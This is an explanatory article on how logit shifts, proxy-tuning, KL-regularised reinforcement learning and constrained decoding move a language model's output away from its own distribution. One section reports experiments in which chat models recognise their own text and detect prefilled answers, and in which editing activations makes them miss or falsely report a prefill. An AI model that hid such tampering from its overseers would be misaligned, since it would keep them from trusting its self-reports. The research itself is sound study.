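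Averaged over five tests, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and the directly tuned chat version. It closed about half the gap on GSM but scored higher than the chat version on open-ended TruthfulQA.

The suggestion that proxy-tuning preserves knowledge is based on the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, where 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were truthful, compared with 85.8% of the directly tuned model's. The other tests of knowledge don't support it. On the multiple-choice version, the proxy-tuned model scored nine points lower. On TriviaQA, where forgotten facts should be easiest to detect, the directly tuned model scored slightly higher at 70B and 3.6 points higher at 13B.

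Open-ended TruthfulQA is also an odd measure of knowledge. The share of answers both truthful and informative was 81.3% for the directly tuned 7B model, 80.4% at 13B and 79.6% at 70B, but the largest model is unlikely to have learned the least. The 7B expert is itself directly tuned, so its high score is some evidence against the view that direct tuning is what harms truthfulness.

Still, the large model contributes something. On TriviaQA, the proxy-tuned 70B model beat its 7B expert by 6.9 points, although the proxy-tuned 13B model beat it by only 0.1. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea and varies the scale of pretraining and fine-tuning separately. Scaling up pretraining tended to make answers more factual, and scaling up fine-tuning tended to make them more helpful. This is consistent with most of the facts coming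 from the large model.

### How much of the gain is caution

TruthfulQA counts a reply that declines to answer as truthful, because it contains no false claim. If the shift mainly made the 70B model decline more often, its truthfulness score would rise even though it expressed no more of what it had learned.

Subtracting the table's share of answers that were both truthful and informative from its share of truthful answers gives the share that were truthful but uninformative, such as outright refusals. This was 6.1% for the untuned model and 7.2% for the proxy-tuned model. Uninformative answers therefore account for only about one point of the 32-point rise, and one point of the 6.5-point lead over direct tuning.

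Hedging is harder to rule out, because a cautious answer can still count as informative. Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities from the untuned 13B model with those from its proxy-tuned version, and listed the words whose probability rose most on TruthfulQA. These words typically occurred in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth", "depending on several factors" and "I cannot provide". On questions about misconceptions, rejecting the premise is often correct, and the model may well have learned that the belief is false. But a small model can also learn to call surprising claims myths without knowing which ones are. Such habits help less on the multiple-choice version, where proxy-tuning's advantage over direct tuning disappears.

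The list also leaves out most of the words that would carry a fact, because it covers only words that appeared at least 100 times in the outputs, and the name of a particular person or town would seldom appear that often. Liu and colleagues' analysis of GSM is more informative. They looked at the tokens that the proxy-tuned model ranked first and measured how much the shift had raised their probability. The average rise was 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right side, where it gives the result. They take this to suggest that proxy-tuning contributes more to reasoning than to factual statements. A simpler explanation may be that once a model has written "16 − 3 =", it probably already gives 13 a high probability, which leaves little room for a rise.

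Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift on TruthfulQA, multiplying the difference between the small models by a number from 0.2 to 2.0. Truthfulness kept rising with strength, while informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then declined. They suggest that too strong a shift makes the model decline to answer more often. Their main experiments used a strength of 1, past the peak in informativeness. Choosing the strength by truthfulness alone would favor stronger shifts even as the answers became less informative.

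### When the new facts come from elsewhere

Liu and colleagues also applied proxy-tuning to GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. They made the expert by training Llama 2 7B on ten articles retrieved for each question. OpenAI's interface showed only the five most probable tokens, so they shifted only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

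GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a net gain of about 80 questions. The two small models, Llama 2 7B before and after training on the articles, were much weaker, scoring 28.4% and 37.2%. The difference between them was useful because the articles covered events that were missing from GPT-3.5's training data.

The output became more accurate and less faithful. If GPT-3.5's training ended in 2021 and the shift corrects its answer about a 2023 election, the new answer reflects what the articles reported, not what GPT-3.5 learned. The shift may not have supplied all 80 answers outright. GPT-3.5 did far better than chance unaided, which Liu and colleagues attribute to guessable questions or possibly to more recent data in its later training. In some cases, the shift may only have tipped the balance toward an answer GPT-3.5 already had good grounds to guess. But the accuracy figure doesn't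 separate these cases from those where the shift supplied the fact.

### Later tests

The best evidence from proxy-tuning for knowledge held by the large model comes from a test in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2026). Hayase, Liu and colleagues steered an untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. Llama and OLMo split text into different tokens, so they combined the models' predictions byte by byte.

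| | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo 2 1B expert | Llama 3.1 8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |

The MMLU result is hard to credit to the expert's own knowledge, because the expert scored 24 points below the combination. Llama alone scored 27.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though it must have learned a good deal about these subjects. Most likely, the untuned model handled the format badly without worked examples in the prompt, and the expert's influence got it to reason towards an answer. On following instructions, where style matters more, the combination did no better than the small expert. Hayase and colleagues didn't compare the combination with a directly tuned Llama on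 these tests, so their results are evidence about whether a shift can bring out knowledge, not about whether retraining would have lost any.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues made that comparison for long reasoning in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025). They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B on six tests of mathematics, science and programming. The large model averaged 35.0% alone and the small one 33.1%, but together they averaged 42.5%. Two fully retrained versions of the large model averaged 51.7% and 60.2%. Steering therefore closed about 45% of the gap to the first and 30% of the gap to the second, far less than in the Llama 2 experiments.

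In one example, the shift makes "Wait" the top-ranked next word where the large model would have carried on, and the model goes back over its work. Inserting "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop worked less well and often led it to repeat itself. The small model's scores must therefore carry some information about when to reconsider, beyond a general push towards longer answers.

The small model's influence on the output depends on the strength of the shift. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the method to models that answer questions about images, at strengths from 0.1 to 1.5. At the best setting, the steered 32-billion-parameter model matched a fully trained model of the same size. As the strength neared 1.5, its scores drifted to those of the small expert, and the large model was adding little.

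*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) argues that training an expert without regard to the model it will steer often limits the improvement. The paper builds on consistent proxy tuning, an earlier method that includes the large model's logits in the sum while the expert trains. Where the large model already gives the right answer, the combined error is small, so the expert learns to add little. This should reduce the double counting that comes from training an expert alone. To avoid constant queries to the large model, Xie and colleagues replaced most of its logits with estimates. They report a rise in average accuracy from 55.92% to 86.85% with 1.38% of the queries that the earlier method needs. Training the expert this way also has a drawback for anyone who wants to know what the large model had learned, because the expert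 concentrates on supplying what that model lacked.

A fixed list of biases, like the one Cohen and colleagues learned, can hold much less borrowed knowledge, because it can't record which answer belongs to which question. They tested theirs on questions outside the training set, and for one multiple-choice test they also shuffled the options so that the right answer had no fixed position. The gains they report therefore most likely came from abilities the model already had. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a fixed list can pick up cues for formatting an answer and for when to stop. Their grader marks a response wrong if it can't extract a final answer, so the list could raise the score by getting the model to state its answer in a form the grader can extract, without changing the reasoning.

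## The case that a model has no single distribution of its own

The arguments so far depend on the unmodified distribution being the model's own. A third view is that a model has no single distribution of its own. Training, prompting and sampling each change the probabilities before anyone shifts the logits, so a logit shift is one more adjustment in a series. On this view, calling the shift a distortion only expresses a preference for the earlier adjustments.

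### Many candidates for the baseline

Developers build a chat model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by a vast number of authors, who contradict each other and are often wrong. Its probabilities follow what people write, which isn't always true. For example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers about it. In the Australian example, a pretrained model's 0.70 for Sydney might be a good estimate of how often people name Sydney.

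The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces answers, and the developer scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each stage produces a different version of the weights, called a checkpoint, with different probabilities. The probabilities also depend on the temperature and on the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company places before the user's message, though neither changes the weights.

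Every checkpoint has an unmodified distribution for every prompt, so the definition alone doesn't determine which one to compare a shifted output with.

### Reinforcement learning aims at a shifted distribution

The resemblance between training and shifting can be made exact. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, the developer wants high rewards but also wants the model to stay close to a reference model, typically the instruction-tuned checkpoint. Write *P*₀ for the reference model's distribution over whole texts, π for any candidate distribution and *r(y)* for the reward of a text *y*. Training tries to maximise

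$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P_0)$$

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as Camargo's served distribution. The reward takes the place of the outside score, and 1/β takes the place of the strength λ.

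Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take the KL divergence of any candidate from π* and expand the logarithm:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P_0) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \log Z$$

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

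The first term is the same for every candidate, so *J* is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reward is 1 for answering Canberra and 0 for the other two cities, and β is 0.5. The reward then multiplies Canberra's odds by *e*², as adding 2 to its logit did, so the best distribution is again 0.31 for Sydney, 0.65 for Canberra and 0.04 for Melbourne. Its *J* is 0.41, compared with 0.20 for the unchanged reference model. Always answering Canberra gets the full reward of 1, but the divergence penalty subtracts 0.80, so it scores no better than the unchanged model.

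Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. They treat training and decoding-time methods as two ways of approximating the same target. Training changes the weights to bring the model's distribution close to the target, while decoding-time methods keep the weights and change how text is sampled, most simply by discarding unacceptable texts and sampling again. Some results suggest that the two can also perform similarly. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), making a base model favour the texts to which it already gives high probability, at decoding time and without any reward, can be competitive with reinforcement learning on task rewards.

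But a reward need not be evidence about the world. It often comes from a model trained to predict which of two texts human raters will prefer, and Korbak and colleagues cite studies in which raters agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. This weakens the argument from odds. Its first step still holds for a chat model, because the unshifted odds depend only on the weights and the input. But the weights already reflect outside scores, and with them any preference the raters had for confident answers.

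When the reward is pass or fail, lowering β brings the optimum closer to the conditioned distribution. How low β must go depends on how often the reference model's texts already pass. Dymetman calculates that for 90% of the optimum's texts to pass, 1/β has to be 4.4 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 2.2 if it passes half the time.

### Reading the identity backwards

Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula around. Any trained model can be written as its reference model multiplied by the exponential of an implied reward:

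$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{P_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to imitate different amounts of training without retraining. At each step, they add λ times the trained model's logits to 1 − λ times the reference model's. A λ of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and larger values exaggerate the effect of training. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at 0 and advised against the crime at 1. At 10 it still condemned the crime, but the text was losing coherence. They report that a model adjusted this way behaves very much like one retrained from scratch at the corresponding strength.

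This is probably the best illustration of the third view. A λ of 1 corresponds to the β that the developer used in training, but it isn't mathematically special, and another developer with the same reward could have chosen a different β.

The shared form also proves little, because almost any distribution can be written as another one multiplied by the exponential of some score, as Camargo's result already implied. A model retrained to do arithmetic and one retrained to praise a sponsor both fit the formula. The identity is informative when we know the reward and have reason to think that training came close to the optimum.

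### Where the likeness ends

The identity applies to whole texts, but decoding software chooses each token before the rest of the text exists. To reach the same target, its shift would have to include an estimate of the reward still to come, which *MAVIS* (2025) obtains from a learned value function. Mixing two models' logits token by token omits this estimate, so the method of Liu, Guo and colleagues would only approximate the distribution they want, even with perfectly trained models.

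Training is an approximation too. The model may be unable to represent the target distribution, and the training procedure may not find the best distribution it can represent. Dymetman shows how large the error can be in an example small enough to compute exactly. Each text has three tokens from a vocabulary of three and passes if its first and last tokens match. About 35% of the reference model's texts pass. The model being trained generates each token using only the one before it, so it generates the last token without access to the first.

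As the reward grew stronger, this model put nearly all its probability on a few passing texts. At a strength of 5, the three texts that repeat a single token had 97% of the probability, and at 10 one of them had 97%. Training had almost eliminated the six other passing texts, which have about 49% of the probability in the conditioned distribution. At high strengths, the trained model was nearly twice as far from the conditioned distribution as the closest model of its kind that Dymetman found.

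Dymetman cites evidence of a similar loss in real models. After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, models are right more often on a single attempt but solve fewer problems over many attempts, sometimes fewer than the base model. Some recent methods also drop the KL penalty, so the identity does not apply to them. With a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, every distribution over passing texts is equally good. Even where developers keep the penalty, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that it often changes little compared with stopping training early. The identity therefore describes the target of one common kind of training, but the finished model may be further from its reference than that target is.

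Training also changes a model's predictions in ways that depend on the context, while a fixed list of biases adds the same amounts everywhere. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers substantially altered the log-probabilities of only a minority of tokens. The trained change is part of the model's internal activity, which later steps can use, whereas a logit shift affects those steps only through the chosen token. This difference matters more if a model processes text differently depending on whether it fits the model's own predictions.

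### Models on their own text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) gives some evidence against the view that language models are only simulators, which can continue text in the voice of any character but have no character of their own. If they were only simulators, a chat model's own answers would be just another kind of text to predict.

They measured entropy, which says how spread out a distribution is:

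$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and 0.80 nats for the distribution over Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages, but the two kinds of text differ in subject and formatting as well as authorship.

A better comparison used five chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. Each model answered the same 20 questions, and G. and Lindsey then ran every model over every set of answers. Each model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had been easy for any model to predict, every model should have had its lowest entropy on those. Llama's entropy was also lower on its own answers than on the others' when G. and Lindsey presented the answers as the user's words or without chat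 formatting, though the gap was largest when the answers were in the assistant's turn.

The pretrained version of Llama showed no such gap, but G. and Lindsey tested it on the chat version's answers, not its own. Their test of OLMo 3 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, avoids this weakness by comparing each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its entropy on the five chat models' answers.

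| OLMo 3 32B checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | No gap | No gap |
| After instruction tuning | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| After training on preferences | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Gap widens | Gap widens most |

Instruction tuning and the preference method both use texts collected in advance, so a model can acquire this sensitivity without training on its own current outputs. G. and Lindsey don't have a full explanation. In separate work, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* reports that the chat version of Llama 3 8B can reliably tell its own writing from people's, but the pretrained version can't.

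In G. and Lindsey's paper, models of about 2 billion parameters had nearly the same entropy on their own text as on other text. The gap grew with size, to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. The abstract's claim that entropy on a model's own text is a third to a quarter of its value on other text, across model families and sizes, therefore can't be right for the smallest models.

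The system prompt also mattered. G. and Lindsey gave Llama one of eight personas to write in, and the same one or another to read in. Its entropy was lower when the two matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. This partly supports both sides. The same weights have a different distribution for each persona, as the third view predicts, but the default assistant has a special status among them.

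### Surprise and later uncertainty

Part of the explanation seems to be surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token before the token appeared. G. and Lindsey held a text fixed, appended a single token chosen from a range of likely and unlikely ones, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + b$$

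Here *H* and *H′* are the entropies before and after the appended token, and *S* is that token's surprise. When a model samples at temperature 1, the average surprise equals the entropy, so *S* − *H* measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. The slope *a* was about the same for chat and web text, and for the pretrained model. The constant *b* was strongly negative only in chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

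The relationship appears to be causal. G. and Lindsey found directions in Llama's internal activity that track surprise. Steering towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards lower surprise reduced it. Steering along the directions that track entropy itself had almost no effect.

Unexpected content had a longer-lasting effect. When asked to "think of a food" and explain its appeal, the chat model kept naming the same few foods, while the pretrained model named a wider variety. G. and Lindsey then started the chat model's answer with "Haggis is", a technique called prefilling. The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the question itself asked about haggis, and the same happened in all eight subject areas they tried. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction, but the figure, heading and abstract all match the result given here.) In the pretrained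 model, the effect was reversed.

They also asked the chat model whether someone had prefilled its answer. In the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The verdict depended on the model's stored activity for the user's question. When they replaced that activity with the activity for a question that did ask for the prefilled topic, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas, the opposite replacement could make the model report a prefill that had never happened.

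The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only just before giving a verdict. The part of the replacement along the directions for entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, so a model might fail to report a prefill even though its uncertainty had changed. These verdicts concern text in the model's input, whereas Lindsey's separate experiments concern concepts injected into a model's activity.

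### What follows for shifted text

If a shift makes the software pick Canberra, the model receives a token to which it had given a probability of 0.20. The surprise is 1.61 nats, twice the average of 0.80 under ordinary sampling. Adding 2 to Canberra's logit raises the average surprise to 1.25 nats, measured by the model's unmodified probabilities. If the straight-line relationship holds for shifted text, the model's later predictions should be less certain than after ordinary sampling, while a shift towards tokens that already have high probability should make them more certain.

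A single unlikely token gives the model little information, but a long run of them might give it more. These tokens also stay in the model's input, so software that records the logits before each shift is applied to them captures the model's predictions for text it might never have generated without the shifts.

This is an inference that still needs testing. G. and Lindsey used other models' text, prefills and single appended tokens, and didn't shift logits towards particular content. Their closest experiment varied the temperature of the pretrained Llama model. Entropy stayed roughly level through the text at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one. The prompts were simple, some experiments used only Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and all the models were much less capable than the best available. A change in uncertainty also isn't necessarily an error, because a model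 that becomes less sure after an unlikely answer may be right to do so.

### Naming the baseline

The third view is right that "the model's own distribution" is an incomplete description unless it specifies a checkpoint, a prompt and a temperature. Once these are fixed, though, the weights determine exactly one distribution for each input, and anyone with access to the logits can calculate how far a decoding-time change has moved the output distribution. A comparison with any one baseline can still be meaningful even though many baselines are possible.

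Earlier reweighting doesn't make further reweighting harmless either. If someone wants to know what a chat model learned from all its training, including its raters' preferences, a sponsor's score added at decoding time still makes the outputs a less accurate guide. The developer's tests of the released checkpoint also don't necessarily apply once that score is added.

G. and Lindsey's results give some reason to prefer the post-trained model in its default role as the baseline, because that model's later predictions depend on whether the text looks like its own. But their evidence is about authorship and uncertainty, not factual accuracy, and a model can be very sure of the next word in a false answer that it wrote. Someone who wants to know which facts a model learned in pretraining may do better with the pretrained checkpoint or a probe.

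In the reinforcement-learning example, training lowered the reference model's probability for Sydney from 0.70 to 0.31 and raised its probability for Canberra from 0.20 to 0.65. Suppose a company now subtracts 2 from Canberra's logit. This returns the served distribution to the reference model's, which is 0.42 nats away from the trained model's. The shift makes the output less accurate whichever baseline we use, because Sydney is again the most likely answer. But two auditors who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about whether the shift is a distortion or a restoration, depending on which model they use as the baseline.

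## The case that distortion depends on the method and can be corrected

Researchers who work on constrained generation, where a model must write valid code or data, avoid the auditors' disagreement. They take the model, the prompt and the temperature as given and state in advance which texts are acceptable. The faithful target is then the model's distribution conditioned on the text being acceptable, and distortion is the distance between that target and the distribution the software samples from. On this view, a logit shift is not unfaithful in itself, since it can reproduce the target exactly. But a shift can also produce only acceptable texts and still sample them with probabilities far from the target's.

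*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to care about distortion. Testers look for bugs by feeding a program many different inputs, which a language model can write. The inputs must be valid, or the program rejects them at once, and varied, or they all exercise the same code. A decoding method that guarantees valid inputs is therefore little use if it keeps returning the same few.

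### What a mask gets wrong

Özgü and colleagues work through a small example in which a model generates five binary digits. It gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. A constraint requires any string that starts with 0 to continue only with 0. That leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. Since these are equally likely under the model, the conditioned distribution gives each a probability of 1/17, or about 0.06.

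A mask blocks a token only if no valid string could continue from it. Both digits pass this check at the first step, so the software picks 0 half the time. The mask then blocks every 1, and the string must be 00000. Masking therefore gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and every other valid string 1/32. This makes 00000 16 times as likely as 10110, although the model assigned them equal probability.

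The exact rule looks ahead. Let *h* be the probability that the model, left alone from a given point, ends with a valid text. The conditioned probability of the next token *v* is

$$P(v \mid \text{valid}) = P(v)\,\frac{h(\text{after } v)}{h(\text{before } v)}$$

At the start, *h* is 17/32. After a 0 the model would have to produce four more 0s unaided, so *h* is 1/16. After a 1 every continuation is valid, so *h* is 1. The first digit then has these probabilities:

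$$P(0 \mid \text{valid}) = \frac12 \times \frac{1/16}{17/32} = \frac{1}{17}, \qquad P(1 \mid \text{valid}) = \frac12 \times \frac{1}{17/32} = \frac{16}{17}$$

After a 1, *h* stays at 1 and the rule leaves the model's even odds unchanged. After a 0, *h* doubles with every further 0, and the rule gives each of those 0s a probability of 1.

The value of *h* before the token is the same for every candidate, so it only rescales the result. The rule therefore amounts to adding the log of *h* after each token to that token's logit. In the example, this subtracts 2.77 from the logit of the first 0, whereas the mask leaves both logits unchanged. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking agrees with the exact rule at a given step only if *h* is the same after every token the mask allows.

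Masking can distort probabilities even when every opening token has the same number of valid endings. In an example from *Attention Meets Reachability*, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model opens with "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4, then finishes correctly with probability 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b". Masking leaves the probability of opening with "b" at 0.4. Given that the model's unmasked text is valid, the probability that it opens with "b" is only 0.004/0.064, or 0.0625, because the model is much less likely to finish correctly after "b" than after "a".

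### The cost of the requirement and the error of the method

Even exact conditioning moves the output away from the unmodified distribution, since it removes every invalid text. In the five-bit example the KL divergence is ln(32/17), or 0.63 nats. For masking it is half of ln 16, or 1.39 nats. An identity that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use explains the difference. For any distribution *q* that produces only valid texts,

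$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P_{\text{cond}}) - \log C$$

where *P*_cond is the conditioned distribution and *C* is the probability that an unmodified text is valid, here 17/32. The first term on the right is never negative, so 0.63 nats is the least that any valid distribution can have, and only exact conditioning reaches it. The remaining 0.75 nats under masking come from the method. The identity also helps in practice. Nobody can usually compute *C*, but it is the same for every method, so the method closest to the unmodified distribution is also the closest to the target.

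The requirement alone can move the output distribution far from the unmodified one. Nie and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for short strings of balanced brackets, with a limit on length and nesting. The model's chance of producing a valid string unaided was about one in ten million, which puts even the conditioned distribution 16 nats from the unmodified one. They measured the error of masking by the total variation between the masked and conditioned distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of texts, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0.44 in the five-bit example. For the brackets it was 0.996, so the two distributions hardly overlapped. For small sets of 3 to 24 valid texts in the data format JSON, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

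The bracket figure is hard to interpret, however, because the model would almost never write the valid texts here. The relative probabilities it assigns them may reflect very little that it learned about brackets.

Many providers use speculative decoding to generate text faster: a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. Engineers call the method lossless because the check preserves the large model's distribution exactly. Nie and colleagues point out that if the software applies a mask first, the check preserves the masked distribution. In 33 combinations of models and requirements, the samples were within 0.007 of the masked distribution in total variation distance, however far that distribution was from the conditioned one.

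### Correcting the samples

Computing *h* requires adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation. Nie and colleagues prove that for grammars in general this is at least as hard as counting the valid strings of a given length, even when the model's probabilities ignore context. Practical methods therefore estimate *h* or do without it.

Rejection sampling, which discards invalid texts and tries again, avoids distortion because the surviving texts follow the conditioned distribution exactly. Each valid text takes 1/*C* attempts on average, which is fewer than two in the five-bit example. But when Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 attempts were valid.

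*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking distorts the distribution and proposed a method called ASAp to correct it. ASAp starts with *h* equal to 1 for every allowed token, which is plain masking. Each sample reveals some continuations that the grammar forbids, and ASAp subtracts their probability from its estimates of *h* at every earlier point in that text. In the five-bit example, sampling 00000 once is enough to correct the estimate of *h* after the first 0. The grammar blocks half the probability at each of the next four steps, so the estimate falls from 1 to 1/16.

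Park and colleagues report that ASAp's outputs often had a higher probability under the model than masked ones. But real grammars have far more dead ends, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to find each dead end before it can correct for it. The number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues write that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, its first 100 samples were further from the target than masked ones.

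Their own method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which improves a text by repeated revision:

1. Generate a text under the mask.
2. Choose a point in it, keep everything before that point, and generate the rest again under the mask.
3. Accept the new text or keep the old one, according to a probability that corrects for the mask's preferences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the last text.

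In the simplest version, step 2 starts again from the beginning. If *y* is the current text, *y*′ the proposed one and *M* the probability of a whole text under masking, the software accepts *y*′ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y')/M(y')}{P(y)/M(y)}\right\}$$

The model's probabilities appear only as a ratio, so the unknown *C* cancels. In the five-bit example, a proposed move from 00000 to another string always succeeds, and a proposed move back succeeds one time in 16. The probability of 00000 starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.27 after one round, 0.16 after two and 0.07 after five, close to the correct 0.06.

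After ten rounds on programming problems with bit vectors, the restarting version had a KL divergence about a fifth that of masking and just over a ninth that of ASAp. Each round requires up to one more full generation. In a small comparison by Özgü and colleagues, this kind of sampling took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid text as their method.

Sequential Monte Carlo works on several texts at once. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) introduced it for controlling language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They say it takes about as much computation as beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial texts. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, extend every partial text under the mask and give it a weight. At each step they multiply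 the weight by the share of the model's probability that falls on tokens the mask allows. They occasionally resample, copying texts with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

In the five-bit example, a string that starts with 0 loses half its weight at each of the next four steps and ends with 1/16, while a string that starts with 1 keeps a weight of 1. If half the strings start with 0, together they hold 1/17 of the total weight, which is the correct share. Their weight starts to fall at the second digit, so the software can drop them early. With a limited number of strings, the result is only approximate, but it approaches the target as the number grows.

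The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token, such as running unfinished code on a test case. Loula and colleagues tested the method on data-science code, database queries, inferring an agent's goals and designing molecules. Small open models using it outperformed models more than eight times larger. Within each problem, the best-performing methods were also closer to the target distribution, which suggests that faithfulness to the target caused some of the improvement.

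### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Özgü and colleagues estimate *h* in advance. They have the model write 1,000 unconstrained texts for a grammar and label every token in each text by whether the finished text was valid. A small model then learns to predict that label from the candidate token and two things the masking software already tracks: its position in the grammar and the set of symbols that the latest characters could still spell. After "bv", the symbol might become "bvand", "bvor" or "bvlshr". At decoding time, the software adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logits of the allowed tokens. The mask stays in place, so a bad prediction can distort the probabilities but can't produce an invalid text.

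They tested the method with Mistral 7B on 14 small grammars for bit-vector expressions. The averages below cover all 14 grammars, and the KL divergence is from the conditioned distribution to each method's distribution.

| | Average KL divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| Correction by a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
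| Correction by logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| Logistic regression, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

Logistic regression with all the information equalled or beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also slightly faster, probably because masking can force the model to write longer texts. It beat masking on three of four database queries, but on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables, its divergence was 0.375, against 0.251 for masking. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one text with the full database grammar.

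These figures count only valid texts that appeared among 1,000 samples from the model, so they can miss errors on rarer valid texts. The training procedure has a related weakness, because if 0.4% of texts are valid, as on the SQLite task, 1,000 samples provide about four positive examples.

Nie and colleagues compare several ways of estimating *h* while the model is running. The one that needs the least computation looks one token ahead and adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would then be allowed, using probabilities the model has already computed. In the five-bit example, it would lower the probability of 00000 from 1/2 to 1/3. On balanced brackets with a toy language model, it reduced total variation from 0.418 to 0.359. Trying four continuations of each candidate reduced total variation to 0.047 but took about 43 model runs per token. On three JSON formats, looking one token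 ahead increased the distortion because a single early choice changed which endings were possible.

The software can compute *h* exactly when there are few enough valid texts to check them all. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid texts and eliminated the distortion, apart from rounding error. They also prove a limit on how much distortion errors in estimating *h* can cause. If *h* averages 0.5 over the allowed tokens and every estimate is within 0.01, the total variation at that step is at most 0.02. If *h* averages 0.05, the same accuracy guarantees only that the total variation is at most 0.25. Accurate estimates therefore matter most when the model rarely satisfies the requirement unaided.

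### Faithful samples and useful ones

Getting closer to the conditioned distribution doesn't always make the output more useful. In the bug-testing experiments, inputs from Markov chain Monte Carlo reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 28.3% for inputs from masking and 29.9% for inputs from ASAp. But among the three versions of the Monte Carlo method, the closer a version came to the conditioned distribution, the less code it reached, though the differences were small. The version that reached the most code concentrated its revisions on places where the model was uncertain. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that this produced more variants of the same input, which may be what testers need.

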